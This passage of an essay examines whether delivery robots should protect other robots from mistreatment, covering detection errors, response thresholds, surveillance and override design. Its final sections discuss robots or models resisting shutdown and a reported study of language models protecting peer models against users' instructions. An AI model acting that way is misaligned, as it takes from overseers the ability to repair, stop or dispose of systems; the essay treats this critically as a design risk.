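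Even so, the result is discouraging for the fourth level of response, objecting to the person. A bystander robot might do better because it isn't complaining on its own behalf, or people might find two complaining robots funnier than one.

### The danger to people nearby

Robots can hurt people even when nobody has told them to use force. In June, Prada (2026) described a video from Xinjiang, China, in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. A Unitree G1, the humanoid model in one of Yang and colleagues' videos, was performing when it spun round and kicked a child in the stomach. The child fell but was not seriously injured. The robot weighs about 70 pounds, less than half as much as the one that bumped into Gordon-Washington.

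Engineers said that the robot was working "as intended". If so, the incident happened without a malfunction, because a child was standing within reach of a robot that was performing a kick. This was a show, so we can't use it to estimate how often a robot that tried to protect another would hurt someone. But a robot that used force would have to move towards a person deliberately, and that person might be struggling, drunk or surrounded by friends.

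The attacker can also make the robot more dangerous. Salvini told VICE that a vandalised robot is a greater hazard than a vandalised phone box because it moves, and that anybody with a stick or spray paint could interfere with how it works. The man in Hollister poured liquid over the second robot. If Daxbot had programmed it to push him away, it might have had to do so with liquid on its cameras.

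## How protective behaviour could be specified and kept under human control

The instruction "protect other robots" is too vague to program into a robot. Before the second robot in the pavement case can respond to the kick, its designer has to decide what it detects, whose actions it ignores, how certain it must be before acting, how it responds, when it stops, who receives the report and who can call it off. Leaving one of these undecided still affects what the robot does. If the designer sets no time limit on obstruction, for example, the robot will keep blocking the man until its battery runs out.

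Serve Robotics points out in an account of its safety standards that it is hard to engineer against harm that nobody has defined in precise, testable terms. The same is true of mistreatment. Researchers can use "persistent offensive action" as a definition because they can watch a recording and discuss it. An engineer needs a condition that a program can check, such as "a person's foot touches the robot, and within one second the robot tilts by more than 20 degrees". However, a pedestrian who trips over the robot could also meet that condition.

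### What the robot detects

Tan and colleagues' program for the toy robot Cozmo detected abuse by checking for sudden acceleration, a displaced head or lift, and swear words from a prepared list. When it detected one of these signs, it prioritised responding to abuse over moving the robot or reacting to people's answers. Each sign can have harmless causes, and some mistreatment doesn't produce it.

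| Sign | Harmless acts that could set it off | Mistreatment it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden acceleration | Picking the robot up, setting it upright, sliding it out of the way | Blocking its path, covering a sensor |
| Head or lift out of position | Freeing a jammed part, tilting the head to see the face | A kick to the body |
| Listed swear words | Cursing at a phone, joking with a friend | "Stop looking", "leave me alone" |

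The two remarks in the last row come from the confederate's script, so an ordinary list of swear words would have missed some of the abuse the researchers had planned. Rescues are a bigger problem because they could have jolted the robot enough to count as abuse. Thirty-eight participants set Cozmo upright in front of the confederate, and 16 moved it, often to get it away from him. A participant who helped it up might then have watched it shut down for another 15 seconds.

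This mattered little in the laboratory, because every session contained eight scripted insults, four of them with physical abuse. Mistreatment is rare on a pavement, so a detector that reacts to every jolt will mostly react to kerbs and people trying to help.

A robot that sees another robot being struck can't directly measure the impact. A rival company's robot would have only its own camera footage, but two robots from the same company could share their data. Accelerometer readings from the robot that was struck, combined with footage from the other, would be better evidence than either alone.

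*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) is more optimistic, arguing that physical attacks are easy to detect because they stop the robot from carrying on with its task. The hitchhiking robot hitchBOT, for example, could not continue its journey after somebody decapitated it in Philadelphia in 2015. But delivery robots also stop when they are stuck, when their batteries fail, and when they are programmed to wait for a person to leave. This method would also miss a kick that didn't stop the robot.

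It may be better to start by checking whether a robot can carry on than by judging how people treated it. A fallen robot needs lifting whether a vandal kicked it, a cyclist clipped it or it misjudged a kerb. If a second robot only tells the operator that the first one is down, it doesn't need to classify anyone's behaviour and can't falsely accuse anybody. It needs to judge whether mistreatment occurred only when its response is directed at a person.

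### Who is authorised

A camera can show that a woman is prising open a robot's panel, but not that the company sent her. The simplest solution is for her to register the repair before she starts. She scans a code with her phone, the operator's system marks the robot as under repair, and the other robots ignore whatever happens to it until she signs off.

Many people who handle delivery robots legitimately will never have heard of such a system. A firefighter may drag one away from a hydrant, and a wheelchair user may push one aside to get past. A designer should therefore let anyone move a robot a short distance, and require registration only for opening panels, cutting the power or taking the robot away. Some vandals who shove robots will then go unchallenged, but that seems better than challenging the wheelchair user.

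Indoors, the people entitled to handle the robot may also dislike it. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) mentions a delivery robot in medical settings that some staff treated poorly and locked away when they could. A nurse might lock it in a cupboard because it irritates her or because she needs the corridor for a bed. She may be entitled to do so in both cases, but the hospital has to decide whether she is, because the manufacturer doesn't know how the ward works.

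Registration can also protect an attacker. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* describes attackers who physically modify a robot to use its access to a building, such as by fitting a device that steals data over wifi. If such an attacker has a valid code, the second robot will ignore him. The company can look for him in its access logs. The company would gain little by having its robots challenge people with valid codes, because most of them are technicians doing their jobs.

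### How many alarms would be true

Suppose that people mistreat the robot in 2% of deliveries, which is the old figure from Berkeley, and that a hypothetical detector is right 95% of the time in both directions. It raises an alarm in 95% of the deliveries that involve mistreatment and stays silent in 95% of those that don't. Over 10,000 deliveries, it would produce the following results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
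|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreatment | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No mistreatment | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are true, or about 28%. The detector misjudges only a small share of harmless deliveries, but there are 49 harmless deliveries for every one with mistreatment, so false alarms outnumber true ones. A company could truthfully advertise this detector as "95% accurate" even though most of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong.

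The actual rate may well be lower. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, puts it at less than 1% of 100,000 trips. At 1%, about 16% of the alarms would be true.

Other estimates are far higher. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* cites prevalence figures for aggression towards robots ranging from 8% for explicit physical abuse to just under 50% for verbal aggression. At 8%, about 62% of the alarms would be true. These figures come from other settings and should not be applied to deliveries, but they show how much prevalence depends on the definition of mistreatment. A company could make its detector look better by counting insults as mistreatment, although a delivery robot has little need to report them.

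The calculation also assumes one verdict per delivery. If the detector instead gave a verdict every minute, and raised a false alarm in 5% of harmless minutes, a harmless 30-minute trip would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Anyone buying such a system should therefore ask how many false alarms it raises per delivery rather than how accurate it is.

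### Which response follows

A false alarm that wastes an employee's minute is much less serious than one that knocks somebody over, so the robot should need more certainty for some responses than for others. Let *p* be the probability that mistreatment is really happening, *B* the benefit of acting when it is, and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

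*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The values below are only illustrative. The harm from a mistake rises quickly from one response to the next, but the benefit rises slowly because a robot that obstructs or pushes the kicker prevents at most a little more damage to the same machine.

| Response | *B* | *C* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the operator | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Obstruct | 12 | 30 | 71% |
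| Use force | 15 | 300 | 95% |

An alarm from the hypothetical detector means a 28% chance of mistreatment, so it could justify only a report. It probably wouldn't justify even an objection to the person, which would require the robot to be 43% certain if *B* were 4 and *C* were 3.

Better detectors could change this. If they still caught 95% of mistreatment, their false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 harmless deliveries to about one in 130 to justify obstruction, and to about one in 1,000 to justify force.

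Asking a person to check each alarm is easier. Suppose an employee looks at the live video after each one and is also right 95% of the time. If her mistakes are independent of the detector's, an alarm she confirms has an 88% chance of being true, which is enough for obstruction but not for force. In practice, their mistakes would overlap, because a camera angle that makes a repair look like an assault could mislead both.

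Choosing the values is the hard part, and it isn't an engineering question. A company would count its own repair bill in *B* but might forget to include the pedestrian's lost time in *C*. Kashani told Semafor that Serve's robots are "built to handle being kicked over", and both he and an operations manager at Coco, a rival company, said that such incidents are too rare to be a notable cost. If so, protecting these robots has little benefit, and every threshold should be higher. A city that licenses delivery robots could reasonably insist on seeing the numbers each company uses.

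Sometimes no probability is high enough to justify an objection. If the people tormenting a robot find its objections funny, as the people who pestered the cookie-offering Nao mostly seemed to, objecting has no benefit even when the robot is right. The alarm on Coco's robots "tends to deter tampering", according to the manager, but that is a siren on the robot someone is trying to open, and a comment from a nearby robot may not have the same effect.

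Appealing to passers-by takes little effort but may not work. In *Too good to be true*, 388 people ignored a Nao robot's offer of free cookies, while only 17 ignored a man making the same offer.

The thresholds are useful for ruling responses out, but a response that passes them must still be proportionate and permitted by the law and the ethics of defence. With a perfect detector, *p* would be 100% and the formula would permit force for any positive *B*, so *B* has to include what happens to the kicker. If saving an axle means breaking his wrist, *B* is negative even when the robot has identified him correctly.

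### When the response stops

Every response directed at a person needs set conditions for ending. A designer could require an obstructing robot to back away as soon as the person stops touching the other robot, anyone with authority tells it to, or 30 seconds pass. It should never follow someone who leaves.

The designer also has to consider what the robot's response may provoke. In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, the visitor insulted the cathedral robot after it had applied a rule for ending off-topic conversations. If the robot had counted the insult as new mistreatment and responded more strongly, it would have escalated a quarrel that its own rule had started.

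A designer can prevent this by letting the level of response go down during an incident but letting only an employee raise it. If the man laughs at a recorded objection and kicks the fallen robot again, the second robot tells the operator and says nothing more. Many people will react badly to the robot, and without this limit it would grow more aggressive each time, so the limit is justified even though the response may look weak.

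### How close a robot may come

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people come from factories. ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, limits how hard an industrial robot may press or strike different parts of a worker's body. It is meant for workplaces where people share a space with the robot and somebody has assessed the risks beforehand. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which assist the people around them. Neither standard covers a robot that pushes an unwilling stranger on a pavement.

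Adopting the factory limits would not solve the problem, because a robot could stay within them and still put someone in hospital. Pedestrians have had no training, and may be young children, elderly or drunk. The limits also apply only to the contact itself, whereas the worst injury from a push may come when the person's head hits the kerb.

A safer specification would rule out planned contact in protective behaviour. If a robot blocks a person at all, it could stop a metre away, stay still, and leave a clear way out that doesn't lead into traffic. Testers could check this with a dummy and a tape measure. They would have to test normal operation as well as faults, since the humanoid that kicked a child in Xinjiang was reportedly working as intended.

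Behaviour that is safe in one robot can become unsafe when several robots do it at once. If every robot is instructed to approach any robot in trouble, and someone kicks one with four others in range, all four will converge on that person. Futurism describes a video from Hollywood in which two delivery robots, apparently Serve's, stopped beside police, firefighters and paramedics who were dealing with a man in distress. One robot backed away after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the man left on a stretcher.

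Nothing suggests that those robots were trying to help each other, and it isn't clear why the second one stayed. But the scene shows how easily robots can crowd people who have more urgent things to do.

Being surrounded by robots would also frighten people. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people stepped back or made other corrective movements more often when a robot entered their personal space than when a human did. Someone with robots on three sides has no room to step back. The same study found that people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, possibly because a fast robot is easier to notice, so making the robots approach slowly might not reassure anyone. The more threatened a person reasonably feels, the stronger their case for breaking a robot in self-defence.

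The company can avoid this by having its server assign one robot to each incident and send the others on their way. If the connection fails, none of them should approach. Extra robots wouldn't add much certainty, because four copies of the same software can all mistake the same repair for an assault.

### Who receives the report

In the table of responses, reporting has a low *C* because the report goes to an employee who can dismiss it. A report sent straight to the police would have a different *C*. If wrongly calling the police on someone had a *C* of 10, the robot would need to be 50% certain, and the hypothetical detector would fall well short of that. Carolyn Marvin's arrest shows that 10 may be too low.

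Companies already say that they use some discretion. Serve is reluctant to call the police over vandalism and, according to Semafor, doesn't try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous. Coco seems to have had a lower threshold for contacting the police, at least in the past. In an email obtained by 404 Media, the company asked Los Angeles police for a call because people occasionally "block our bots or attempt to break into them". Breaking into a robot is a crime, but someone who blocks one may be protesting or just standing on the pavement.

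The employee needs the robot's location and condition and a short clip of what happened. If the fallen robot belongs to another company, telling that company which corner it is lying on would be enough to get it rescued. The second robot's owner could withhold the video unless somebody had a legal right to it.

Employees also need time to check each alarm. A company making 10,000 deliveries a day would receive 680 alarms, and spending one minute on each would take more than 11 hours of staff time. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false, so after a few weeks the staff might stop looking carefully, and their check would then add much less than the calculation above assumes. Reporting only robots that are down or open would reduce the number of alarms.

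### Recording as surveillance

A delivery robot already films the street to navigate, so recording mistreatment doesn't require new cameras. But the purpose of the footage changes, because the company now wants to keep it, search it for misconduct and perhaps pass it on.

Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 October 2026, shows how much freedom a company may give itself in using and keeping the data its robots collect. The robots record audio and video for purposes that include protecting them from theft and vandalism. Serve may also use the data to train AI models and to model how people move around, and may share marketing and analytics data with authorised third parties. It sets no fixed date for deletion. How long it keeps the data depends on its legal and contractual obligations and on whether it might need the footage to defend itself against claims.

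The notice covers people in the street, unlike the policy that 404 Media examined in 2023, but it gives them few rights. Serve states that the privacy rights it describes for residents of California and other states do not apply to information collected in public spaces. A customer in California can therefore ask the company to delete her phone number, but a passer-by filmed behind the kicker apparently can't use the same right to have footage of her face deleted. A court or regulator might read the law differently.

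Serve also promises to give robot footage to the authorities only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena. That is stricter than its conduct in March 2023, when an employee emailed video to the police without a subpoena. But a more general part of the notice allows the company to share information to protect its own rights, property or safety. It isn't clear which passage would apply to a video of someone kicking a robot.

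The Los Angeles police said in 2023 that they receive footage only from robot companies that are victims of a crime. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the statement describes only their practice up to then and doesn't stop a detective from asking for more.

False alarms make these problems worse. If the company kept a clip from every alarm, it would store 490 clips of harmless behaviour for every 190 of mistreatment, all filed under vandalism. The robot could instead keep only the minute before and after an alarm, and the system could delete the clip after three days unless an employee had confirmed the alarm. The company could also blur everyone except the person involved, avoid face recognition, and log who watched each clip. These limits would hardly hinder the company, which mainly wants to recover its robot.

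Recording may even make human witnesses less useful. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the victim of an attack might not look closely at the attacker if they assume a robot is filming, because people tend to remember things less vividly when they have photographed them. Passers-by might also pay less attention, and if the robot was facing the wrong way, its footage would not make up for what they missed.

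### Who can override the robot

The operator should be able to cancel any response at any time, and police and emergency workers need to be able to move the robot without asking the operator first. Deciding what power to give everyone else is harder.

One option is to let anyone lower the robot's level of response but allow only the operator to raise it. Anyone on the pavement could then press a button or say "back off", and the second robot would retreat and fall silent. The person kicking the first robot could do this too, so obstruction would be almost useless against a determined vandal, but he would not be able to delete the recording or cancel the report. A technician or a frightened child could also make the robot retreat without it having to recognise them. For a robot that delivers lunches, being easy to stop seems more important than being able to obstruct a vandal.

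### The objection from human control

People need to be able to repair, test, switch off and scrap robots, and much of this looks like mistreatment. In a depot, a technician may cut the power to 20 robots in a row, pull out their circuit boards and send the frames to be crushed. Robots built to protect one another could get in her way. That would be worst when a robot was malfunctioning and she had to stop it quickly.

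The risk that a protective robot will interfere with human control depends on how its behaviour is specified. A robot following a rule such as "if a robot falls over near you, tell the operator" reports the fall but has no goal of protecting the other robot. A system that pursues a general goal, such as minimising harm to robots, is much riskier, because every shutdown counts against the goal and the system may find ways of preventing shutdowns that nobody thought to forbid. Cooney and colleagues raise a similar worry about robots that protect people, since an overprotective robot could prevent violence by keeping everyone apart, which would be devastating. In the same way, a fleet that minimised harm to robots might avoid its own technicians.

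IEEE Spectrum introduced the Yale experiment with sad robots by joking that robots must rely on their friends for safety, "their friends being other robots". A designer who took the joke literally and gave robots something like loyalty to each other would create the conflict the objection describes.

Loyalty might also appear without anyone designing it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported in 2026 that all eight language models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model, against their users' instructions and without being told to. The paper didn't test robots, so it doesn't show that a model controlling a robot would defend another robot in the street. A program that only steers a robot around pedestrians is also far less capable than these models. But some companies may want large models to direct their robots, and they shouldn't assume that a robot has no tendency to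 protect others just because nobody specified one.

A defender of protective behaviour can reply that three restrictions would remove most of the danger. Authorised acts would be exempt, no response could block or delay a person's command, and the robot would report to a human before doing anything else. Engineers can build much of this into the machine so it doesn't depend on the robot's judgement. The off switch can cut the power directly instead of sending a request to the software. The protecting robot can be built without any way to send commands to the other robot or access the system that schedules repairs and disposal. It then couldn't prevent a shutdown electronically, whatever its software did.

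The exemption works only if the second robot can tell who is authorised, and the person who most urgently needs to stop a dangerous robot may be a passer-by with no code. Letting anyone order the second robot to back off helps, but only if the passer-by knows she can.

It is also unclear what counts as blocking a command. A robot parked in front of an off switch obviously does so, but it is less obvious whether a robot does when it objects to a technician shutting down another robot. The objection may still make her hesitate, as the NAO robot's pleading did to people who were entitled to switch it off. Even a report could delay her if company procedures required someone to clear the alarm before she continued. The safest rule is that robots stay silent near a registered repair or shutdown, and that alarms never pause the work.

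A robot that has to report mistreatment before intervening needs a working connection and an employee who is awake. The designer has to decide whether the robot should do nothing or act alone when either is missing. For delivery robots, doing nothing is clearly the better choice, because at most some property would be lost.

With a large learned model, engineers can't confirm that the restrictions work by reading the code. They would have to test them, for example by switching off and dismantling robots in front of another robot and checking whether it moved, spoke or altered any record. They should vary the circumstances, since a robot that ignores a routine repair might still react when a stranger handles the other robot roughly while doing the same work. Passing a thousand such tests would be reassuring but would not prove that the robot would behave the same way the next time. This is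 another reason to limit what the robot can physically and electronically do.

The exemption also leaves a robot with no protection from its own operator. This doesn't matter if robots are only property, but if a robot could suffer, every other robot would have instructions not to stop the people best placed to mistreat it. A second robot with the power to resist those people could also block a necessary repair, so a human inspector with the right to enter the depot would be a better safeguard.
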